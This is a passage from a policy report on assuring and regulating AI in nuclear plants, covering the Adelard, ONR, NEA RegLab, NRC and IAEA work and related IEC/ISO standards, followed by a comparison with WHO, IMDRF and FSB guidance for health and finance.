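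AI makes all of these conditions hard to meet. Plants have few recordings of serious accidents, so tests are least likely to include the most important situations. When a model is retrained, the evidence for it has to be gathered again from the start. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's study for the British regulator, adds that developers often cannot write a complete specification of correct behaviour, since a task that could be fully specified would probably not need AI.

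Conventional software is easier to test partly because engineers can read its code. If a program responds correctly at 300 and 310 degrees and its code contains no special rule for the range between them, it will respond correctly at 305. An AI model's output can change abruptly between two similar inputs, and inspecting the model's structure does not give engineers the same assurance. Adelard concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to give enough confidence when there are as many possible inputs as there are with images or video.

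The three regulators therefore say that if nobody can determine how often the AI fails, the licensee should assume that it will fail, and show either that the plant can tolerate the failure or that an independent system of known reliability will deal with it. The licensee still has to understand how the AI can fail, because a backup designed for a missing output won't help against an output that is plausible but wrong. Where a failure would be catastrophic and no conventional system could intervene, the regulators say that AI would be "very challenging" to justify.

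Eighteen months later, in March 2026, Adelard reached much the same conclusion. It found that an AI component could not yet be as reliable as conventional software, and that for all but the simplest applications the obstacles were effectively insurmountable with the technology then available. British law does not rule AI out on these grounds, because it requires licensees to reduce risks to as low as is reasonably practicable, and a system with an unknown failure rate may still remove more risk than it adds.

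ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), published a month after Adelard's study, is slightly more optimistic. ONR agrees that research has not found a suitable way to assure AI where failure would have significant consequences, but it now sees "indications" that good architecture may allow licensees to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. The progress has been in the design of the system around the AI, and engineers still lack the number they would like for the AI itself.

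### Sandboxes and the NEA's regulatory laboratory

A regulatory sandbox lets companies and regulators work through a new technology together before anyone applies for permission to use it. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes the first British trial, in 2023, which used mock safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an installation or system is safe enough. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records that companies at the NRC workshop asked the US regulator for sandboxes too.

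An international pilot followed that November. *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) reports that it covered the governance of AI that plans plant maintenance by itself and AI that writes safety documents. The NEA then took up the idea as the International RegLab Project, which runs from March 2025 to August 2027, with four planned cycles on different subjects. The NEA's *International RegLab Project* states that a cycle does not offer a shortcut through existing procedures, permanently change regulation or amount to a regulator's endorsement.

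The regulators of Canada, France, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States support the project. Korea takes part through a research institute, KAERI. The project also cooperates with the IAEA's network for innovation at operating plants and with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry. China, Russia and India are not on the list, so any agreement leaves out some of the countries that build the most reactors.

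The first cycle dealt with AI that watches live data from a large number of sensors and looks for behaviour outside the expected norms. About 30 regulators, licensees, vendors and technologists met in Toronto on 23 and 24 October 2025, and NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* lists the four purposes they considered for the system:

- to detect faults early
- to understand and manage the plant's risk as it changes
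- to schedule maintenance according to risk
- to justify running the plant closer to its operating limits.

The last purpose is very different from the first. If the AI only adds a warning to the plant's existing alarms, a missed fault leaves the plant no worse off than before, as long as operators keep watching those alarms. But if the licensee uses the AI to justify a smaller safety margin, the plant may have less margin to absorb a missed fault. The software could be identical in both cases, but the licensee's claims for it would move it up from region one on the three regulators' chart.

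Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes how the participants began with a statement of the problem and the opportunity, developed it into a use case, and wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection. They then examined these in depth over two workshops. A mock case is useful because its writers must state the evidence that each claim needs, and regulators can object before a company spends money on the wrong tests.

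The participants concluded that an AI system's ability to explain its output is helpful but not sufficient where safety is at stake. They wanted defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers, so that no single failure leads to an accident. Fixed rules or a physics model could confirm the AI's answer, or the AI could be used only as a second opinion on a conventional analysis. They also suggested independent checks of the data and tight limits to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on.

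According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, AI systems have to "show their working" with justifications that people can quantify and audit. A licensee probably cannot do this fully while nobody can quantify the probability that the AI fails. A licensee could still report the system's uncertainty about a particular alarm, or its record on past faults, and a regulator could audit both, but neither would give the probability of failure.

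The participants also asked whether giving regulators access to a plant's live data could shift legal responsibility away from the licensee. People may start to expect regulators to act on the data, including any AI warnings they receive.

The report on the first cycle, published in 2026, mostly confirms that much is still missing. It recommends working groups to write good practice guidance. NEA lists their priorities as standards for verifying and validating AI, practical limits on where to use it, ways to manage the remaining risk, better training, and common labels for data. NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* records a similar discussion, in which speakers from Canadian, German and US bodies stressed validation and the quantification of uncertainty. The recommended groups have not been created and still need a mandate, which takes the subject back to the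 second step.

The first cycle is useful evidence of which arguments specialists from several countries found too weak, and it shows that people with different interests could agree on what was missing. Because the case was hypothetical, the cycle provides no data on how often an AI monitor misses a fault. The participants called the process logical, inclusive and effective, but they were assessing their own exercise, and none of the regulators had to make a decision that someone could challenge in court.

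The second cycle came closer to current AI. About 40 people from eight countries met in Jeju, Korea, from 6 to 8 May 2026 to discuss AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) says that the agents' job was to improve equipment reliability and plan maintenance, both under human supervision and with full autonomy. This is similar to the turbine problem, but the software can do far more by itself. The forthcoming report should show whether the participants accepted the fully autonomous version. The third cycle is about remote operations. In September 2025 the organisers also listed AI and cybersecurity as a topic, but it was not the main subject of either of the first two cycles.

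### The British test on real proposals

While the international group worked on a hypothetical case, ONR ran another sandbox in the UK with applications that licensees were considering. ONR reports that the project ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and covered the use of AI to interpret X-ray-type images of welds and to characterise nuclear waste, which includes separating intermediate-level from low-level items. ONR used the chart from the three-regulator paper to explain its aim of moving gradually from the corner with low autonomy and low consequences towards the centre. The principles have therefore influenced at least one regulator's work, although they are not binding.

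Real proposals revealed practical problems that a general principle can hide. Nuclear manufacturers make few bad welds, so there are few images of defects for an AI model to learn from. A developer can borrow images from another industry or generate artificial ones, but then has to show that they resemble images of real defects in nuclear welds. The shortage also makes testing harder, because a model could correctly pass thousands of good welds and still miss a rare crack.

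There were also problems with suppliers. A licensee is legally responsible for its plant even if a contractor provides the AI, so it needs enough expertise to judge the product and enough evidence from the supplier to support its safety case. Suppliers may refuse to share commercially valuable details such as training data, and ONR advises licensees to deal with this early in the relationship. This possible refusal is probably the finding that matters most for general-purpose models, because their developers are much larger than most nuclear licensees and have little reason to share such information for one customer.

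ONR found no fundamental reason why the two proposals would be incompatible with British regulation, but it adds that the report is not a formal regulatory position and that a separate team would assess any real application. A government fund for AI projects paid for the work, and one of the project's two stated aims was to accelerate deployment, which makes the finding less surprising.

The sandbox was also limited to models that do one task, learn from labelled examples and do not change in use, so it does not provide evidence for a product such as a control-room chatbot. ONR explains that a person can check whether a single-task model has found a defect in an image more easily than they can validate a generative model with many purposes.

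### Language processing for event reports

In a separate project, the NRC, France's nuclear regulator ASNR and the German reactor safety organisation GRS are developing a framework for regulators that want to use natural language processing, software that analyses human language. Each organisation contributes case studies. The NRC says the US part involves classifying and analysing operating experience, such as the written accounts in event reports, with expert judgement "firmly in the loop".

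An event report is a prose account, for the regulator, of what went wrong at a plant. One report of an operator misreading a display may mean little, but twenty such reports from different plants may show that the display is badly designed. Few people have time to read decades of reports looking for such patterns, but software can sort them quickly.

This task is fairly simple to test, unlike advice in a control room. Suppose experts have read 1,000 reports and found 50 in which someone misread a display. If the software finds 45 of these and wrongly flags 30 others, it misses 10% of the relevant reports, and 40% of its alerts are false. The NRC can decide whether that is good enough, and staff can read the flagged reports themselves. The figures would be less reliable for a new type of reactor whose operators describe events in different words.

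The case studies could give other regulators a method to copy and some evidence of how well it works. Regulators can't learn from them how to license AI in a plant, because the software in these cases is used by the regulator and controls nothing. The term "language processing" covers everything from simple word counts to large language models, so it doesn't show whether general-purpose AI is involved. When the NRC updated its account in November 2026, the three organisations were still working on their joint paper. Experience with such tools may transfer quite well between countries. At an NEA workshop for regulators, one of the organisers called the regulators' experiences with AI tools, data security and human oversight "remarkably similar", according to NEA.

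### The US review of more than 500 guides

The NRC also reviewed whether its existing rules leave room for AI, beginning in June 2023 and publishing the results in October 2024. The NRC says the review covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. The NRC found the framework generally sufficient, with some areas that need clarification or more guidance. In February 2025 an NRC data scientist described the regulations as flexible enough to adapt to AI, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

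The Southwest Research Institute, which did the analysis, asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave reviewers adequate help to evaluate the AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 71 guides, fewer than one in seven, had potential gaps.

The second and third questions are easy to confuse, and the headline finding depends mostly on the second. A guide that asks for an accurate calculation without naming a method allows AI, but it may give an NRC reviewer no way to judge whether the AI's calculation is accurate. "Flexible" then means that an applicant may submit the proposal, whether or not anyone can assess it.

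The institute sorted the gaps into eight categories. The largest covers periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the guides imply that a person does the work. Some guides on control rooms explain how to keep the air breathable, which would matter less if AI ran the plant and nobody was there. Large language models came up in the radiation protection category. Companies may want them to track rules, recommend actions and write reports, but the guides imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks, which reflects the NRC's underlying requirements.

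Most of the binding regulations state what a plant has to achieve without specifying who does it or how. Nuclear Engineering International mentions two exceptions, the calculations of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness (a material's resistance to cracking). The regulations require physics-based models for these, so a model that has only learned patterns from data would not be acceptable. A company that wants to use one would need a rule change or an exemption.

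The review describes one country's documents well, and another regulator could ask the same three questions about its own documents. But searching for conflicting wording can't show whether an AI system is safe, and a rule that seems to fit AI on paper may prove unsuitable when a regulator receives the first real application.

An NRC working group then considered nine options for the 71 guides, which Dennis (2025) presents in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. The group preferred guidance such as a desk guide for staff or a single regulatory guide on AI for all subjects. The less desirable options included revising the old guides one by one, relying on AI standards from professional bodies, new rulemaking, and making no changes. The group recommended starting with specific topics, such as online monitoring, and letting each subject area choose a suitable type of document.

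This is a reasonable way to avoid rules that are out of date before they take effect, but it may produce several documents that treat the same model differently. Waiting also leaves applicants and evaluators without guidance, and Dennis notes that neither can then easily tell whether an application is complete. In November 2026, two years after the review came out, NRC still described updates to its guidance as a possibility.

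## Writing nuclear guidance and technical standards for AI

Many nuclear regulators are much smaller than the NRC and rely on the IAEA and international standards bodies for technical detail. These bodies have so far given them little on AI. The IAEA has published a general report on using AI in power plants, but no safety standard or security guidance specifically on AI. The closest text it has planned is due in 2029. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have written more, though mostly about AI in general.

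### The ranks of IAEA publications

The IAEA's Safety Standards are the most influential. They consist of fundamentals, requirements and guides, and IAEA review teams compare a country's arrangements with them. They don't bind member states (Johnson and Duchac, *The Development of the New Idea Safety Guide*, 2017), so a licensee must follow them only if its own country has adopted them.

The Nuclear Security Series is also voluntary and has four levels, from fundamentals down to technical guidance. Nilsson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*, counts 48 documents since 2006. The Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, made up of member states' representatives, reviews and approves them.

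The Nuclear Energy Series is about making good use of nuclear technology. Experts write its texts, which must stay within the limits set by the Safety Standards, and member states can comment before publication. But *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, the IAEA's 2025 report on AI, includes the series' usual notice that its recommendations are experts' opinions and not a consensus of member states. The agency also issues technical documents (TECDOCs), which give practical or background information and don't go through the committees that approve safety standards.

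| Series | Levels, highest first | AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Standards | Fundamentals, requirements, guides | None devoted to AI |
| Nuclear Security Series | Fundamentals, recommendations, implementing guides, technical guidance | None devoted to AI; a revised technical guidance text that includes AI is planned for 2029 |
| Nuclear Energy Series | Basic principles, objectives, guides and methodologies, technical reports | A technical report on deploying AI in nuclear power, September 2025 |
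| Technical documents | One level | A text on the safety and security implications of AI, still a draft in July 2025 |

The only finished text in the table is therefore at the lowest level of a series that is not presented as consensus. A regulator should not treat it like a safety guide, even though a vendor may call it "IAEA guidance on AI", which is loosely true.

### From proposal to publication

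The planned security text is a revision of the IAEA's 2018 guidance on protecting control systems in nuclear facilities from cyberattack. The formal proposal, IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025), has a provisional timetable:

| Stage | Planned date |
|---|---|
| IAEA staff approve the proposal internally | July–August 2025 |
| Review committees approve the proposal | December 2025 |
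| Staff inform the Commission on Safety Standards | March 2026 |
| Staff and consultants write the draft | 2026 |
| Staff, then the committees, review the draft | First half of 2027 |
| Member states comment | Second half of 2027 |
| Staff revise the draft and review it again | First quarter of 2028 |
| Committees review it again and approve it | Second quarter of 2028 |
| Staff decide whether to consult further, then edit the text | Third quarter of 2028 |
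| Publication | First half of 2029 |

That is more than three and a half years after the first internal approval, if there are no delays. Participants at an IAEA meeting in 2022 had already stressed the importance of a revision. Six committees must review the text because it affects safety, transport, waste and emergencies as well as security.

A safety standard takes nearly the same route. The main difference is that the Commission on Safety Standards, made up of senior officials from national regulators, approves both the proposal and the final draft. The last stages can be slow. By June 2014, IAEA staff had dealt with member states' comments on the draft safety guide *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014), but the agency did not publish the finished guide until 2016.

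In December 2025 the commission supported a faster procedure. Rostechnadzor (2025), the Russian regulator, reports that the procedure would replace two stages of document review with one and cut review periods from 120 to 60 days. Staff would also use AI to process documents. In March 2026 the commission was due to consider a draft plan for carrying out its long-term programme.

The shorter review period would make little difference by itself, since sixty days is about 5% of the timetable above. Dropping the second round of review could save perhaps another six months, but a new text would still take about three years from proposal to publication. The writing takes up most of 2026, and the reform doesn't obviously shorten it.

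The commission also agreed to review its more than 130 standards every five years. This could matter more for AI than a faster procedure, because the 2016 instrumentation guide was not scheduled for review until 2026. Reviewers must consider whether a standard still fits the technology, even if they don't end up revising it.

### What the 2025 report advises

The IAEA's network for innovation at operating plants set up a working committee to write the AI report. Consultants met three times in Vienna between July 2023 and August 2024, and a larger technical meeting took place in the United States in March 2024. Of the 59 people listed as contributors and reviewers, 24 worked in the United States, 10 in Canada, 9 in China, and none in Russia, India or Japan. This partly supports Iran's concern that a few countries will write the guidance for everyone else.

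The report tells plants to begin by asking why they need AI and whether another technology would do. It then goes through possible uses, such as screening inspection images for flaws or helping to plan work during a refuelling shutdown. Most of these uses were still in pilot projects.

The report gives general-purpose AI more attention than most nuclear texts do. Companies have tested large language models for summarising training documents, setting exams and answering questions in several languages, and some use them to search decades of maintenance records. The report also suggests that an AI assistant could replace the help manual in a control room. A wrong answer there could matter far more than a badly written exam question, but the report sets no separate acceptance criteria for such an assistant.

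According to the IAEA, language models are harder to trust than smaller models because a plant that adapts another company's model knows less about the training data and is less able to predict the model's behaviour. The model may also be easier for an attacker to manipulate with specially written inputs.

Like the Canadian, British and American regulators, the report recommends fixed operating limits and a backup in case the AI fails. It also recommends regular audits and practice in switching to manual control. A plant can introduce autonomy gradually by running the AI alongside its normal procedures before giving it more responsibility.

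But the advice is inconsistent on the most important question, whether AI may be used in safety-critical systems. The report tells plants to isolate AI from safety-critical systems "such as reactor control". Shortly before, it gives the examples of an AI system for reactor control that has to stay within strict limits and one for emergency shutdown that needs a backup. A licensee could quote one passage to justify connecting AI to reactor control, and a regulator could quote another to forbid it. A committee of member states might well have caught this inconsistency, though it might have taken a long time to resolve it.

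The advice on data is more useful. Plants own the operating data that developers need, but plants often lack the skills to build AI models. A single plant may also have too few examples of a rare fault. If plants pooled their data, the industry could build common test sets and compare products before paying for them. To protect sensitive data, plants could remove identifying details or have developers run trials on site.

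The report also tells licensees to contact their regulator early, even if the AI does not affect the terms of their licence. They should explain whether the model is locked or keeps learning, how they will notice if its performance gets worse, and what happens when a sensor stops sending data. A small regulator could turn these points into questions for an applicant without waiting for a safety standard.

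### The safety text that is still missing

The report expressly leaves the safety and security of AI applications to "a dedicated IAEA publication", presumably the TECDOC that staff were still drafting when the IAEA director general reported in July 2025. The agency therefore described at length what AI could do for plants before it published its account of how to keep AI safe.

The forthcoming TECDOC will not be a safety standard. Nilsson found in April 2025 that neither the safety standards nor the security guidance directly addressed AI. A new text normally takes more than three years, so any AI standard published by December 2026 would have had to be well advanced by April 2025.

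There is little sign that one is being prepared either. The newest projects listed in GRS's *IAEA Safety Standards Series (NUSSC)* (2025) in August 2025 were about ageing plants, accident risk, site selection and emergencies. The two new projects the commission approved that December deal with decommissioning and unsealed radioactive sources.

AI could still be added when an existing standard is revised, such as the 2016 instrumentation guide or the IAEA's 2016 requirements for the design of nuclear power plants. A separate proposal with the same title, IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025), calls for a full revision of the design requirements. These rank above the guides, so a sentence on AI in them could have more effect than a whole TECDOC. However, neither the proposal's title nor its proposed action mentions AI, so a member state that wants such a sentence will have to ask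 for it.

Meanwhile, regulators have to apply standards written for other technologies. SNETP's *IAEA-NEA Joint Workshop on Safety Considerations in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* includes a topic on how to do this for AI and robots in facilities that make or process nuclear fuel.

### Technical standards from IEC and ISO

IEC subcommittee SC 45A writes the technical standards for instruments, control systems and electrical power in nuclear facilities. Its main AI text so far is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements for suppliers to meet. According to IEC (2023), the report explains the basics of AI, lists proven and potential uses, and proposes a structure for a future series of nuclear AI standards.

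ISO and IEC are further along in their joint work on AI in all industries. In 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, and guidance on AI risk management. Nilsson lists both and notes that accredited bodies certify compliance with such standards.

A management system certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, such as assigning responsibility and assessing risks. It doesn't show that the company's model gives correct answers about a particular reactor. A licensee could reasonably ask a language model supplier for the certificate, since a supplier without such procedures is a poor choice, but the licensee would still have to test the product.

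Functional safety is closer to what a nuclear regulator needs. It is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as when a sensor detects that a boiler is overheating and a controller cuts off the fuel. A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC describes the risks and limitations of AI in such equipment. The report is meant to make developers aware of them, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN.

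ISO and IEC have planned a more demanding successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's project entry for the requirements, the specification covers AI that carries out part of a safety function, AI that engineers use to design and check one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from a system that uses AI. In February 2025, Germany began its own project to adopt the specification. Companies will have to use it together with the functional safety standards for their industry, so it won't replace nuclear standards.

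### Why a language model can't meet an ordinary software requirement

Standards for safety software usually require traceability. Engineers have to link every written requirement to the code that fulfils it and to a test that confirms it, and all code should trace back to a requirement.

Suppose a program must open a relief valve when pressure stays above 160 bar for two seconds. An engineer can point to the lines of code that do this. She can test the program at 159, 160 and 161 bar, and check that nothing else in the code opens the valve by mistake.

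Suppose the requirement is for a language model to name the correct procedure when an operator describes an alarm. The engineer can't point to the part of the model that does this, because the same billions of numbers also produce all its other answers. A software company trained the model long before the plant wrote the requirement. The model can also do many things nobody asked for, such as inventing a procedure. Tests can cover only some of the ways a worried operator might describe the alarm.

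Developers can switch off the randomness in a model's choice of words, so that the same question normally gets the same answer. This repeatability would not be enough, because an operator who changes one word of the question may still get a different answer, and no requirement specifies which changes in wording should affect the answer.

According to the IAEA report, deep learning models are hard to inspect, which may limit their use wherever a standard requires formal proof that software meets its specification. *Past Present and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (2025), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, concludes that the nuclear sector urgently needs new ways to test and certify AI.

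The main alternative is to apply the strict requirements to another part of the system instead of the model. In the alarm example, the plant could let the model choose only from a list of approved procedures. Conventional software would display the official text of the chosen procedure and check that the plant's temperature and pressure match the conditions for using it. Engineers could trace every line of that software to a requirement, which they could not do for the model.

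This partly solves the problem that nobody can define a safe range for written advice, because the model no longer gives written advice. The model might still choose the wrong procedure from several that match the plant's condition, so operators would need another way to find the right one. The plant would also lose much of what makes a language model attractive, such as its ability to explain an unfamiliar situation. That loss may well be acceptable in a control room but unnecessary in a training centre.

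### Computer security guidance

The IAEA has published several texts on computer security, including two in 2021, but Nilsson found that they don't specifically address AI. The 2018 text on control systems doesn't either, which is one reason for the revision due in 2029.

AI may be only a small part of that revision, and a few paragraphs on it could fulfil the mandate. The IAEA proposal lists AI with remote operation, smart sensors, wireless networks and cloud computing. The outline has one heading for all "emerging digital technologies", and none of its three planned annexes is about AI. The proposal plans for between one and ten weeks of staff time and five meetings of consultants, which isn't much for a text that also has to cover compact reactors, transport and radioactive sources.

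The proposal also deals mainly with technology that a plant installs. *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2026) treats attackers' use of AI as a separate risk. Publicly available models can help even fairly unskilled attackers write malicious software, study information about a plant and compose convincing messages to its staff. Even a plant that bans AI from its own computers is exposed to this risk. The revision could address it when it clarifies the "design basis threat" for computer security, which is the description of the attackers that a facility must be able to withstand.

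The IAEA's guide on protecting nuclear information was also in the last stages of revision in late 2025. *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, a paper on the draft revision, explains that the old guide concentrated on keeping documents and files confidential. That focus is too narrow for AI, because someone who secretly changes a few thousand readings in a model's training data can make the model miss a fault without stealing any information.

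Case Lackner was previously scientific secretary of the committee that approves the IAEA's security guidance. She and Zarka drew on an October 2025 workshop with 20 technical experts and concluded that risks from AI and connected devices were outpacing national and international guidance. They recommend that organisations update practical guidance continuously and that the nuclear sector learn from industries that adopted these technologies earlier.

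They also want plants to put reliability and resilience ahead of trying to stop every attack. For reliability, designers ensure that digital systems cannot affect the functions that keep a reactor safe. For resilience, a plant prepares to return quickly to stable operation after an attack. This advice should stay useful because it does not depend on knowing which attacks the next generation of models will make possible.

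### Whether nuclear security law covers AI

Nilsson, a former director of the IAEA's nuclear security office, examined whether existing treaties are adequate for AI. The most important is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. It originally required states to protect nuclear material only during international transport. A 2005 amendment extended protection to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport.

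The treaty has no specific requirements for computer security, and neither it nor the amendment mentions particular methods of attack. But under the amendment, a state should base its protection on its own current evaluation of the threat. Nilsson concludes that the principles are general enough to cover AI.

For example, attackers might use AI to generate a false face or voice and get through an access gate. A state that learns of this should consider it in its threat evaluation. It can then change the design basis threat, and its regulator can require licensees to show that their gates would detect the deception. In this way, a treaty that does not mention AI can still lead to legal requirements for protecting a particular gate against it.

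A state can also fail to take that route without clearly breaking the treaty. The principles apply only insofar as they are "reasonable and practicable", and each state evaluates the threat for itself. The IAEA provides security services when a state asks for them, but it has no power to inspect security as it does safeguards. The claim that the law covers AI is therefore defensible as a reading of the treaty, but it is weak evidence of what plants do.

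Coverage also has gaps. Nilsson counts 165 parties to the convention but only 137 to the amendment, so 28 states have accepted the original duties without the wider ones. Neither text covers sealed radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals, unless they contain nuclear material. A separate treaty on nuclear terrorism makes it a crime to misuse such sources, and UN Security Council resolutions oblige all states to act against terrorism and to secure nuclear material.

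Nilsson is sceptical about revising the treaties for AI, because the technology would change during the negotiations. The amendment's slow progress supports her view. Work on strengthening the convention began in 1999, and 20 years after the parties approved the amendment, some still had not joined it. Governments can act faster after a disaster. They adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and it entered into force a month later. For now, getting more states to join the amendment and update their threat evaluations would probably help more than adding an article on AI.

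### Texts that are out of date when they appear

The most obvious risk at this step is that the technology will change before the text is published. The last drafting meeting for the IAEA's 2025 report ended 13 months before publication. Most of its language model examples are about searching, summarising and teaching. Eight months after the report came out, specialists at the NEA workshop in Jeju were discussing AI agents that plan maintenance by themselves.

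Translation and adoption by national bodies add further delay. The German edition of the IEC's 2023 report on nuclear AI is dated November 2025. For AI terminology, it refers to an ISO and IEC standard from July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT (DIN, 2025). The revised security guidance could be even more out of date when it is published, because its gap analysis dates from September 2024 and publication is due in 2029.

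Writers can reduce this problem by separating lasting requirements from details that change quickly. A requirement to show that the plant stays safe if the AI gives a wrong answer could remain in a safety standard for decades. A list of ways to manipulate a language model may be out of date within a year, so it belongs in a TECDOC or on a web page that staff can revise without consulting six committees. However, the detailed text would have less authority, and a supplier could more easily ignore it.

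A regulator that wants the 2029 text to cover attackers who use AI can pursue this without a new mandate. It can send examples to the drafters in 2026 and raise the matter through its country's committee member when the committees first review the draft in 2027. If that fails, the best remaining chance will be the comment period in the second half of 2027, because the timetable allows only a few months for changes after that.

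## Guidance on general-purpose models in medicine and finance

Nuclear regulators may have to wait until 2029 for IAEA security guidance that includes AI. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance on general-purpose models in January 2024, less than fourteen months after ChatGPT came out. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities, finished its advice to banks and other financial firms in October 2026. Neither text is binding, but both deal directly with the kind of AI that most nuclear texts do not yet cover.

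### What WHO asks for

WHO's guidance covers large multimodal models, which accept one or more types of data, such as text and images, and can produce other types. WHO equates them with general-purpose foundation models, according to MEDBOX's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*. In 2024 WHO added that nobody had yet proved they could do a wide range of tasks. That doubt is out of date, but WHO's definition still fits current models.

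MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* reports that the guidance makes more than 40 recommendations to governments, technology companies and healthcare providers. They cover five areas of use, including answering patients' written questions, patients' own research into their symptoms, and clerical work.

Baker McKenzie's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance* (2024) explains that governments have the primary responsibility for setting standards. WHO also wants them to provide public computing power and data sets to developers who agree to follow ethical principles, according to UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*. This could work well with universities and small companies, but the largest developers have their own computers, so the offer gives governments little influence over them.

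WHO's full guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), also advises governments to have an agency assess and approve models for medical use, if they can afford it. WHO asks developers to involve patients and clinicians in the design and to build models for well-defined tasks. It asks hospitals not to use models in unsuitable settings.

The last point matters most in poorer countries. WHO gives the example of a health ministry in a low-income country that asks a model to summarise how a disease is treated. The model might describe a treatment appropriate only in a rich country, according to AuntMinnie's *WHO: AI use in low-income countries could be 'dangerous'*. A developer could easily miss this in testing, because the summary would be correct for the country where the developer works.

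The guidance has reached the fourth step because WHO has published a final edition, though parts of it are general enough to be read as principles. It takes effect only where a government writes its own rules, and governments that don't write them face no penalty.

### Approving a model with no single use

Medical device regulators normally start from a product's intended use. The manufacturer states what the device is for, and the regulator examines the evidence for that use.

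A company that sells software to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays can test it on, say, 1,000 X-rays that doctors have already labelled. The regulator can then judge the misses and false alarms, as with the software that sorts nuclear event reports.

A large multimodal model may read an X-ray, but hospital staff can also ask it to summarise a patient's history, suggest a dose or draft a letter to a relative. Citeline's *WHO Releases Ethics Guidance On Generative AI Use In Health Settings* quotes WHO on such models' "ability to carry out tasks they were not explicitly programmed to perform". If staff use the model for 50 tasks and each needs a test of 1,000 cases, the developer needs 50,000 cases. If it updates the model four times a year and repeats the tests with new cases each time, it needs 200,000 cases a year. There would still be no evidence of how well the model performs any other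 task that staff later give it.

One option is to approve a product built around a general-purpose model, such as software that only drafts reports on chest X-rays. The regulator can test that product. But the manufacturer may have bought the model from another company, which can change it. And if the product has a free text box, staff will probably use the product for other tasks.

The model's developer can also avoid the process by claiming no medical purpose. Device laws generally depend on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so a chatbot sold as a writing assistant can stay outside them even if thousands of doctors ask it for diagnoses. WHO's recommendation on legislation would close part of this gap because it covers models used in health care, however they are marketed. The drawback is that a government would have to decide what to do about a product its doctors already have on their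 phones.

### The device regulators' ten principles

In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published ten principles for developers in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, found them practically identical to principles that American, British and Canadian regulators had presented in 2021, so their substance predates ChatGPT.

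The IMDRF's principles for AI medical devices are sensible for devices that do a single task. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New IMDRF guidance on AI medical device development*, developers should understand the intended use and have people on the team who know the clinical work and the risks to patients. They should also test under realistic conditions, monitor the device in use, manage the risks of retraining and protect it against cyberattack. A developer of a general-purpose model would struggle to specify the intended use, because the model can be used for many tasks.

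The spread of the principles is more encouraging. In the 2021 text, also called *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, the three regulators identified areas where the IMDRF and standards bodies could take the work further. A little over three years later, the IMDRF, which has more members and includes China, had adopted almost the same text. This is a precedent for taking the 2024 paper on AI in nuclear applications, which regulators from the same three countries wrote, to a similar forum.

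The IMDRF text has reached the third step, shared principles. The United States, Britain and Canada had already published their own, also as principles rather than rules. In *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration says the IMDRF version "can inform" good practice. The only risk for a manufacturer that departs from it is that the regulator may find its evidence unconvincing.

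The forum is now working on the fourth step. In April 2026 it released a draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, with appendices on evaluation metrics and labelling. The draft links each stage of a device's life to the relevant principles, according to RAPS's *IMDRF drafts framework on best practices for using AI in medical devices*. A member that wants help with general-purpose models could press for a worked example in which the manufacturer buys the model from another company and learns of an update after it has happened.

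### Why banks' shared suppliers worry supervisors

The G20 group of large economies created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 financial crisis. It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and international standard-setting bodies. Its decisions are not legally binding. It examined AI in 2017 and again in 2024, when it identified four main weaknesses that AI could make worse: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyberattacks, and poor models or data.

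The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes how banks' dependence on outside technology suppliers arises in stages. Few banks have the money or staff to train a leading model, so many must either use another company's model or go without generative AI. They usually access that model through a cloud company's computers, which contain chips from even fewer suppliers. The same technology companies increasingly sell several of these products together, which is convenient for a bank but makes it harder to switch suppliers.

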